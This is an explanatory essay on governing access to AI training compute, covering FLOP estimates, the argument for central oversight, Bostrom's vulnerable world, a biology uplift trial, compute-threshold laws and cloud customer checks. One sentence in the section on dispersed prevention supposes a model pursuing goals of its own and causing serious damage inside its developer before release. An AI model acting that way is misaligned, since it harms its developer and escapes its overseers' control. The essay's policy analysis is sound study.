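# Centralised and Decentralised Governance of Access to Training Compute for Powerful AI

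## Training compute and what centralising control over it means

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling the hardware it runs on. Developers build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, by running enormous calculations on thousands of specialised chips. These chips have to be manufactured, housed and powered, so a government can count or withhold them more easily than data and software, which are easy to copy and can cross borders unnoticed. Some researchers and policymakers therefore want a public authority to oversee large amounts of computing power, so that no reckless or malicious group can secretly build a dangerous model. Libertarians object that such an authority would coerce people who have harmed nobody, while decentralists object that it would give too few people too much power over an important technology.

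The quantity in dispute is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

### What happens in a training run

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very long formula, full of multiplications and additions, whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is trained on text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes in a stretch of text and predicts each next token. After each batch of text, the training algorithm compares the predictions with the actual tokens and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

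*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) calls this first stage pre-training and everything after it post-training. A pre-trained model has learned a great deal about the world but does not yet follow instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more carefully chosen material, turns it into an assistant and improves particular skills such as programming. Meta also added safety measures at this stage. It then published the parameters, which makes Llama 3 an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it or fine-tune it further without repeating the pre-training.

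Running a finished model is called inference. Producing one answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service produces billions of answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already used most of the world's AI compute, and that fine-tuning typically needed much less compute than pre-training.

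An AI chip is a processor that performs very many of these multiplications at once. Sastry and colleagues use the term only for high-end data-centre chips, not for those in laptops and games consoles. A cluster is a set of chips that works as a single system. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, eight to a server, in a cluster that filled part of one data-centre building. At 700 watts each, the chips alone could draw more than 11 megawatts. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results at every step, so developers have usually kept them close together on very fast links. Decentralised training is an attempt to do without that proximity and speed by having many independent participants train one model over the internet.

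### Counting the operations

Engineers count the work in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. The two look alike and differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, one to multiply it by a number and one to add the product to a running total. For a model with N parameters, that is 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, 4N, so training takes about 6N operations per token.

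The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. Each chip managed about 400 trillion FLOP/s in practice, some 41 percent of its theoretical peak, so 16,384 of them would need to run without interruption for about 67 days, or 26 million chip-hours. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 30.84 million chip-hours. Meta logged hundreds of interruptions, most often from faulty chips, which may explain part of the gap. The estimate is close for such a crude rule. The Llama figure is more than a hundred times that of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

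The number of parameters, N, can be counted in different ways. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that translate tokens into numbers, while an equally influential later study, nicknamed Chinchilla, included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. The choice of N matters far more for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for any given token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts the active number into the formula and gets 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Using the total number would give a result about thirty times higher. The largest Llama 3 model is almost the same size as Trinity Large and was trained on a similar amount of text, but it took nearly thirty times the compute. An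 official who estimated training compute from a model's advertised size could therefore be badly wrong.

FLOP measure how much computation a finished piece of work took, while analysts measure the capacity to do such work in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times that of the H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is approximate because peak rates are an imperfect guide to what a chip achieves on a real task. A compute threshold, an amount above which a legal duty applies, can be set for either the work or the capacity, and a 2023 American executive order used both.

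Developers now use far more chips than Meta used for any single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's usage at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than a hundred times the Llama cluster. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to inference. The other half went to research and, if 2024 is a guide, most of that was for experiments rather than the final training of any model. So a duty that applies only to a model's final training run covers a fairly small part of a developer's computing.

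### Owning, seeing and forbidding

"Centralised compute" may refer to ownership (a few parties own the chips), visibility (one body can find out what everyone is doing with them) or veto (one body can forbid a use). A critic of large technology companies and a critic of regulators can both complain of "centralisation" but want opposite remedies, because the first means ownership and the second means the veto.

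At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Public visibility was nonetheless poor. Epoch has to estimate the companies' fleets from earnings reports, power figures and analysts' estimates, and its 90 percent range for what Google DeepMind uses runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Some governments required developers to report very large training runs, but this left much of the chips' use unreported. Monitoring only the best-known laboratories would not have been enough either, because Epoch's median estimates for the five largest American developers total about 6 million H100-equivalents, compared with its reference estimate of 16 million in operation worldwide.

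The cloud companies knew more. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that a data-centre operator can tell how many chips a customer is using, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through them. An operator can also refuse to serve a customer. Competing private firms therefore each had some ability to monitor their own customers' use of compute and to deny them access.

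Now suppose that fifty thousand universities, businesses and clubs own the same chips, each holding only a tiny share, and that every sale is recorded in one public register. Ownership would be dispersed, but information about it would be centralised. Such a register remains a proposal. In the version that Sastry and colleagues describe, makers and resellers would report each transfer of an AI chip to an international ledger, each chip would carry a physical identifier, and auditors would look for missing chips. The registrar would have no power to forbid anything, and would know where the chips were but not what they were used for. Finding that out would require some other method. Network traffic offers one clue, since chips that serve the public constantly exchange data with the internet, whereas chips used for training typically draw on data stored nearby.

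*Central oversight* means that a single authority, or a few acting together, has the power to see, set conditions on or forbid the use of large amounts of compute, whoever owns the chips. It includes arrangements in which several parties share control. Heim and colleagues discuss cryptographic protocols that would divide control of a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs among several parties, each with a vote or a veto, and they compare these to the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. One mechanism would govern every such run, but no party could operate it alone.

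### From a register to a single project

Proposals for central oversight range from a list of names to a world monopoly. In rough order of weight:

| Form | What chip owners and developers must do | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enter themselves and their hardware on a list | Learn who holds large amounts of compute |
| Reporting | Declare large training runs, or large customers | Notice a large run, perhaps before it ends |
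| Audit | Open records or machine logs to inspectors | Test whether the declarations are true |
| Licence | Obtain permission before a large run | Refuse, or attach conditions |
| Cap | Stay below a fixed amount of compute | Rule out everything above the line, whoever asks |
| Single international project | Leave the largest runs to one joint body | Train frontier models itself and bar others from doing so |

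Reporting includes customer checks, which require chip sellers and cloud providers to establish who is buying. Auditing is less familiar and technically harder, because the calculations on a chip are commercially valuable and sometimes private. Sastry and colleagues mention chips that would keep a tamper-resistant log of their work, which a developer could later show to an inspector. They also warn that the reports would be an attractive target for spies, a risk that arises even before anyone is refused permission.

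The largest step is from audit to licence. Under the lighter forms, a developer may proceed unless another law prohibits it, and the authority acts afterwards, if at all, whereas a licence requires the developer to wait for approval. Heim and colleagues would reserve this kind of prior restraint for harms too large to compensate for afterwards. Even for these harms, critics expect licensing to keep out competitors and eventually give the licensed companies influence over the licensor.

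The order is only rough, because it reflects the power to veto training runs better than it reflects visibility into them. One form of cap would use chips that can make fast connections only to a small number of other chips, so that nobody could assemble them into a large cluster. Such chips did not exist when Sastry and colleagues wrote. If they did, they would constrain every buyer without anyone's work being inspected, and someone who cared chiefly about privacy might well prefer them to thorough reporting and audits. The joint project's place in the order depends on whether others may compete with it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, lists it among compute-governance measures under its usual nickname, "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. A laboratory that several governments fund together, and that private companies remain free to compete with, is closer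 to a subsidy than to a prohibition. It belongs at the heavy end only if the same governments close the field to everyone else, which would give one institution ownership of the largest runs, visibility into them and a veto over them.

The number of people a control affects matters as well as its form. A register of every home computer would intrude on more people than a licence that only five companies in the world need. Sastry and colleagues therefore advise governments to exempt small-scale computing altogether, which would spare most small actors (individuals, groups and companies with budgets far below a frontier developer's).

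### Where libertarians and decentralists part

Libertarians object to state coercion of people who own and use computers peacefully. They hold that someone who bought a machine honestly and has harmed no one with it may use it without permission, and that a government needs very strong grounds to interfere. Decentralists object to concentrated control over AI, whether by a state or a company. The two objections often look like one because both apply to a powerful licensing agency.

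A private monopoly separates them. Imagine a company that buys up nearly all the world's AI chips at prices the sellers are glad to accept, and then rents them only to customers it likes. A libertarian whose complaint is coercion has no complaint here. Nobody took anything by force, and an owner may decline to rent. (The company's history might change the verdict. The United States and the European Union have each put about $50 billion into their chip industries, and Washington decides which chips China may buy, so a monopoly that owed nothing to any government would be a rare thing.)

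Decentralists consider control by a company about as bad as control by a government agency. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and a prominent decentralist, names big business and big government among the forces that become dangerous when power concentrates in them, according to CoinMarketCap's account of his essay "Balance of Power", *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration*. *Liberation Through Radical Decentralization*, an earlier essay by Buterin and Weyl, lists the monopolisation of technology alongside political corruption as a cause of public discontent. The same criticism can apply to bodies that neither seek profit nor hold public office. After OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, a passage reproduced in a Fortune (2023) article on Buterin's ideas criticised the company's structure for centralising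 power in "an undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people".

Decentralists and libertarians also disagree about remedies. If a parliament ordered the chip monopolist to sell half its stock, or to rent to anyone on equal terms, many decentralists would be pleased, but libertarians would object to the order, even though they had no complaint about the monopoly itself. Some decentralists would also rather not depend on parliaments. Buterin, whom ForkLog quotes on the design of software projects, wants founders to build in "mechanisms that prevent power from concentrating" from the start, and libertarians need not object to that.

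## The case for central oversight, premise by premise

Libertarians and decentralists both object to a conclusion. The argument behind that conclusion has five premises:

1. Some AI models could let a small group do mass harm.
2. Punishment or compensation afterwards is not enough to deal with such harm.
3. Building such a model takes more compute than a small group can gather unnoticed.
4. An authority can see compute, count it and withhold it.
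5. No dispersed means of prevention suffices, that is, none that leaves the work to many separate companies, courts and users.

Therefore a central authority must oversee large amounts of compute.

The argument depends on what "must" means. Oversight *helps* if it makes catastrophe less likely. It *suffices* if the world would then need no other protection. It is *required* if every arrangement without it leaves too much danger. The first four premises support the claim that oversight helps. The claim that it is required also needs the fifth, and Sastry and colleagues concede that the features which make compute easy to govern do not establish this claim. They also do not claim that oversight suffices, since they expect some dangerous uses of small amounts of compute, such as specialised military systems, to call for other measures.

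The argument also depends on the assumption that preventing the harm justifies the loss of liberty and the concentration of power. Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion because they disagree with that assumption.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known defence of the first premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is not specifically about AI. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The secret leaks, no government can confiscate all the world's glass, and hundreds of people each destroy a city out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

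Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems that involve vital security interests. People also have very varied motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade.

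The more a single use of a weapon destroys, the harder the weapon can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Suppose that five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If those people could instead use the year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to fall within a few years. People who worry about AI and biology usually have something like the pathogen case in mind.

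Bostrom sees two general remedies. The first is preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. In his illustration, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings as they arrive, and officers respond to anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. The second remedy, global governance, has to accompany the first because one state that declined to watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom does not recommend building any of this, and says it could protect despots from rebellion. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. According to a published abstract, the economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), was sceptical that technology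 is making the world more vulnerable in this way and drew attention to the dangers of relying too much on governance.

Compute oversight is far milder than making everyone wear a camera. Bostrom proposes universal surveillance as an answer to a weapon that anyone could make from common materials, and he grants that restricting materials works well against some other threats. People who want to oversee compute are betting that powerful AI is more like a bomb that needs uranium than one that can be made with glass. If ordinary computers turn out to be enough, a compute authority will either become ineffective or have to monitor a great many of them.

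### Why the number of actors matters

Suppose that n actors have a dangerous capability, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing it over some period. The chance that a given actor refrains is 0.999. If the actors behave independently, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times, so

P(at least one misuse) = 1 − 0.999^n

For ten actors this comes to 1 percent, for a hundred to about 10 percent, and for a thousand to 63 percent. Keeping the number of holders small therefore greatly reduces the risk, at least for a while. If the 0.1 percent is a yearly figure, ten holders reach the same 63 percent after a century.

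Independence means that knowing what one actor does doesn't help you predict what another will do. Real people share ideologies and copy one another, and Bostrom expects that one successful attack would give many more people the idea. In the extreme case, where all thousand actors would attack in the same circumstances, the chance of any attack stays at 0.1 percent, but all thousand would attack at once. The average number of attacks is one whether the actors are independent or act together.

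The formula also gives every actor the same probability. If one of the thousand is certain to attack and the other 999 never would, the average probability is still 0.1 percent, but an attack is certain. All the benefit would then come from finding that one actor, which favours checks on who the customers are over a general cap on compute.

The 0.1 percent figure is only an illustration. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the share is exactly one in a million, the chance of misuse is 0.1 percent with a thousand holders and 63 percent with a million. So the case for restricting access depends heavily on how widely the capability would spread.

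Well-meaning agents can also cause harm. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a certain step alone. Each agent honestly estimates the step's value, with some random error. If the step is harmful, one over-optimistic estimate is enough for somebody to take it. If each agent has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as before.

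If the true value of the step is −1 and agents' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent will wrongly act about 16 percent of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one acts rises to about 58 percent. Their clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, where they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have imported rabbits but had not. The equivalent in AI would be a developer who sincerely believes that publishing a powerful model's parameters will do more good than harm, when most of its rivals believe the opposite.

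Under the paper's remedy, the principle of conformity, people in this position should hold back by enough to cancel the bias. They can pool their information, require a larger apparent benefit before acting alone, or defer to a vote or a law. Only the last of these looks much like central oversight, and national law just moves the problem to the level of countries, where the most optimistic one decides for the rest. The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a step. If every party to the shared "start switch" for training runs held a veto, the most pessimistic one would decide, and some worthwhile runs would never happen.

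Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not obviously support their view. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, when most people with the same access presumably thought he should not. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues explain the historical record by saying that people may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier societies deferred to authority so much that they benefited from more unilateral action. That is possible, but it makes the principle hard to apply, because one would first have to know whether a given field currently has too much unilateral action or too little.

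### What a laboratory trial found

So far the first premise rests on hypothetical weapons. Experiments can test whether AI gives people dangerous abilities they would otherwise lack, an effect known as uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this in a biology laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and received no training in laboratory technique apart from safety instruction.

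Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus (a harmless one, carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein). Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

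Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI produced a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and wrong reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

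The headline result is weak evidence of no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is more informative, and makes it unlikely that these models more than tripled the success of novices like these on an average task.

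An attacker would face difficulties that the participants did not, but might also have advantages they lacked. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, an inventory of materials and a simplified version of the DNA work, and they never had to combine the steps into one project. However, a small group bent on harm might well include a trained biologist, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Developers have also released much stronger models since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. For biology, then, their trial leaves the first premise unproven but does not show that it is false.

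It is even weaker evidence about attacks on computers. A novice who follows good written instructions can still contaminate a dish of cells, but code that works for an expert works for a novice too, so tests run on a computer are closer to real attacks. Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility of models that design sophisticated viruses able to spread across the internet. But the first premise requires mass harm, and most break-ins cost somebody money and kill no one, so a model could make them much easier without meeting that premise.

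### When the penalty comes too late

Societies deal with most dangerous conduct after the event. Courts jail the offender and make somebody pay compensation, and the prospect of this deters most people. The second premise is that neither compensation nor deterrence works for mass harm. Nobody could pay compensation on that scale, which is why Heim and colleagues accept prior restraint, and punishment does not deter people who do not mind being caught. Bostrom argues that for a destructive enough technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every culprit were certain to be caught.

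He also does not expect much from reducing the number of such people. Halving it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. It would help only if the number of willing users needed to cause a catastrophe lay between the old total and the new one, and nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one or ten thousand.

This is persuasive about fanatics, but much less so about companies. A frontier developer has assets, insurers and executives who fear prison, so the threat of a ruinous lawsuit or prosecution should influence it a good deal. The actors whom punishment deters least therefore mostly can't afford the largest training runs. An advocate of oversight needs to show how an actor who is hard to deter could still end up with a powerful model. A fanatic might gather the compute, or obtain a model that a respectable company built. Companies can also be reckless, because a race rewards speed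 and a fine due after a catastrophe may do little to offset that reward.

### Who can gather the chips

In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, Heim said that fewer than a hundred actors worldwide, and probably fewer than thirty, were ordering more than a thousand AI chips for a couple of months at a time. That count must be well out of date, since Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents are in operation, which would be enough for 16,000 clusters of a thousand.

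Most people still cannot afford the chips needed to train the largest models. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, whose author worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, put the price of leading AI chips at $10,000 to $40,000 each. At those prices, the 16,384 chips that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model would have cost roughly $160 million to $660 million, not counting buildings or electricity. A rich criminal organisation might find that much money, but a club of enthusiasts would not.

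The third premise requires only that someone would notice such a purchase, which is a weaker claim than that no small group could ever afford it. Renting is cheaper than buying, but the cloud company then knows how many chips the customer is using. A determined group could still rent a tenth of what it needs from each of ten companies, none of which would see anything unusual. This is one of the better reasons for a central register rather than separate checks by each company, provided that chips in ten places can train one model well.

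This premise is vulnerable because it is about building a model, and a group can avoid that expense by downloading an open-weight model or stealing a closed one. The cost of reaching any given level of ability also keeps falling.

### Seeing, counting and withholding compute

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it, and a chip running one person's work cannot run another's at the same time. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up how fast each type runs. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When they wrote in early 2024, the Dutch company ASML made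 all the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

They rate compute against the other ingredients of AI and against the finished model:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
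|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Algorithms are hard to restrict because they are ideas, and once a researcher has published one, copies stay in circulation even if the original disappears. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Talent is hard to govern because officials cannot measure a researcher's ability precisely (citation counts, for example, favour older scientists), and because privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a government may investigate or interfere.

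These ratings show that compute is the easiest ingredient to control, not that it is the most important. The people who developed the transformer, the network design behind current language models, used about as much data and compute as others already had, so a regulator who monitored only chips would have missed this advance.

Each of the four properties has limits in practice. Most large data centres contain ordinary servers, so a satellite image of a big building with many cooling units does not show whether anyone is training AI inside. Sastry and colleagues note that a determined state could also put its chips underground, at considerable cost. Chips are easier to count than the work behind a given model, as the case of Trinity Large showed. Withholding chips works best before delivery because, as Heim points out, a chip already abroad is much harder to reach than one in a cloud company's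 data centre.

Still, the fourth premise is stronger than the others. *Asterisk* counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world able to make advanced AI chips, and the chips already carry serial numbers that are fairly hard to remove. The obstacles to tracking industrial quantities of chips look more political than technical.

### Whether anything less would do

In most industries, rules cover the use and sale of products and place few restrictions on research. Sastry and colleagues give several reasons why that approach would be inadequate for the worst risks from AI. A single copy of a model runs on fairly little hardware, so officials could not find every copy. Thieves can steal a model that its developer meant to keep private. A pathogen design can spread far beyond the place where somebody asked for it. A model that pursues goals of its own might do serious damage inside the company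 that made it, before any release. These are all reasons to act while a model is still in development, when compute is the ingredient that officials can most easily track.

But acting early does not require acting centrally. Cloud companies could check their own customers, and developers could agree among themselves to safety tests before each large run. Heim suggests that a scheme might well begin voluntarily, and he expects some laboratories to sign up. The many-actors arithmetic shows the weakness of purely voluntary schemes, since a dangerous customer may need only one provider that skips the checks. This supports rules that bind every provider, but it does not establish whether one authority must also see all the information or have the power to forbid a run.

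Supporters also disagree with the fifth premise in a less obvious way, by treating compute control as a stopgap. Heim thinks that as training methods improve, controlling compute does little more than provide extra time. He and Wiblin conclude that the only lasting protection would be for police and governments to keep better AI than criminals have and use it for defence. Both find this prospect uncomfortable because the AI systems might have to fight one another too fast for people to follow. This protection would also not be especially dispersed, since governments and a few large companies would keep the strongest systems.

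Even if every dispersed method failed, the central method would not necessarily have to work on chips. For biological attacks, Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. Such a rule would apply however much compute an attacker had used, and it would not require oversight of anyone's computers. A natural objection is that a general-purpose model might help with many kinds of attack, and that nobody can list in advance all the laboratories, machines and materials that would need guarding. The strength of this objection depends on which threats future models turn out to pose. If engineered disease is by far the worst of them, guarding the DNA supply may provide much of the protection expected from compute oversight, with less interference in computing.

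## How central oversight of compute works in law and in proposals

Lawmakers have enacted only the milder forms of central oversight for AI developers, mostly duties to report and to publish safety plans. The strictest control in force is US export law, which lets officials block chip exports to a particular country or customer. Controls built into chips exist only as designs, and a worldwide ban on large training runs only as a draft.

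### Training thresholds

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a law that applies during training needs some other sign of danger. Four measures have used a compute threshold:

| Measure | Threshold | Status | Main duties | Permission needed to train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | No |
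| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information before release, report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | No |
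| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | No |

None of these measures requires a developer to get permission before a training run, and no other law in force appears to. The EU Act imposes the earliest duty. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen well before training ends, but the developer may keep training in the meantime. China requires providers of many public AI services to file with regulators before launch, which comes after training. Britain relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing by its AI Security Institute.

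Once a model is finished, the European Commission can demand information, conduct its own evaluation, order the model off the market and fine its developer. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. These powers resemble ordinary product regulation more than licensing, so they do little about harm that occurs inside a laboratory before release.

Which models are covered depends heavily on where the threshold is set. The largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American ones. At the speed it achieved in practice, Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^26 in about 177 days.

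The American order also had a threshold for hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives it as a peak rate of more than 10^20 operations per second together with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so this meant a cluster of roughly 100,000 of them. At 40 percent of its peak, such a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A duty to declare the cluster would therefore tell officials that somebody could soon carry out a very large run, even if that person had not announced one. (The order set a much lower training threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.)

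Compute thresholds go out of date. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold set at the frontier soon covers models far behind it. The EU Act lets the Commission change the threshold but has no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. A higher threshold keeps ordinary developers outside the law's scope, but it is hard to reconcile with the worry that a fixed amount of compute can train a more capable model each year.

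A developer can also gain capability without adding much to the official count. Ansari sets out four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- Fine-tuning an existing model, when the fine-tuning alone falls below the threshold.
- Transferring abilities from a larger model, for instance by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the larger one's outputs.
- Training a small model below the threshold and then adding parameters to it.
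- Spending more compute on each answer after release, which improves the answers without any further training.

Careful drafting can close some loopholes in training-compute thresholds. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning by the developer, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. No similar fix exists for the compute a model uses to answer queries, because that isn't training.

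These laws all depend on figures from the developer. Ansari found no independent technical check on reported training compute in the United States, the European Union or Britain. A large company with many employees and a reputation to protect would take a serious risk by lying about a run of 10^26 operations. The reporting duty is a much weaker constraint on a group that never intended to obey the law, and such a group would be unlikely to contact the regulator at all, so reporting thresholds mainly help regulators supervise respectable companies.

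Congress has not yet replaced the federal order. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The revised bill would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one, and would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the provisions described would require developers to get a licence before training a model.

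### Customer checks by cloud companies

A cloud company's usage records can provide an account of a training run that is independent of the developer's. Customer checks would link those records to a verified identity. Ansari describes checks on who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and why it says it wants the chips. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would also keep a running total of the customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. The provider wouldn't need to look at the customer's code or data.

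If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP and H100s achieved 40 percent of their peak performance, a customer would cross it after about 7 million chip-hours. A warning set at half the threshold would come after about 3.5 million. The provider could then question the customer, inform the authorities or, if the law or the contract allowed it, suspend the account. All of this is technically easy for a single provider.

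A customer who splits work among several cloud providers can stay below the warning level at each. Detecting this would require someone to combine the providers' totals and identify customers who use more than one name. A customer refused by one provider can also try another, perhaps in a country without checks, and chips that the customer owns don't appear in any cloud provider's records.

Software can help establish whether a customer is training AI. According to Ansari, classifiers trained on records from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used signals such as power draw and memory traffic to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if AI training is rare. For example, if 1 percent of jobs were AI training and the classifier were wrong about 5 percent of jobs of either kind, then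 out of 10,000 jobs it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, or about five false alarms in every six. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

American policy on customer checks has changed direction several times. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department published a draft in January 2024 but had not finalised it when the order was revoked a year later, and no general duty of this kind appears to have replaced it.

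The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reintroduced checks through export law, making them one of the conditions for selling certain chips to China, to prevent unauthorised remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the revision and extended the checks much further ten months later.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

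From 2023, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026), and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. A new rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this.

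It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau reviews applications case by case and can refuse them.

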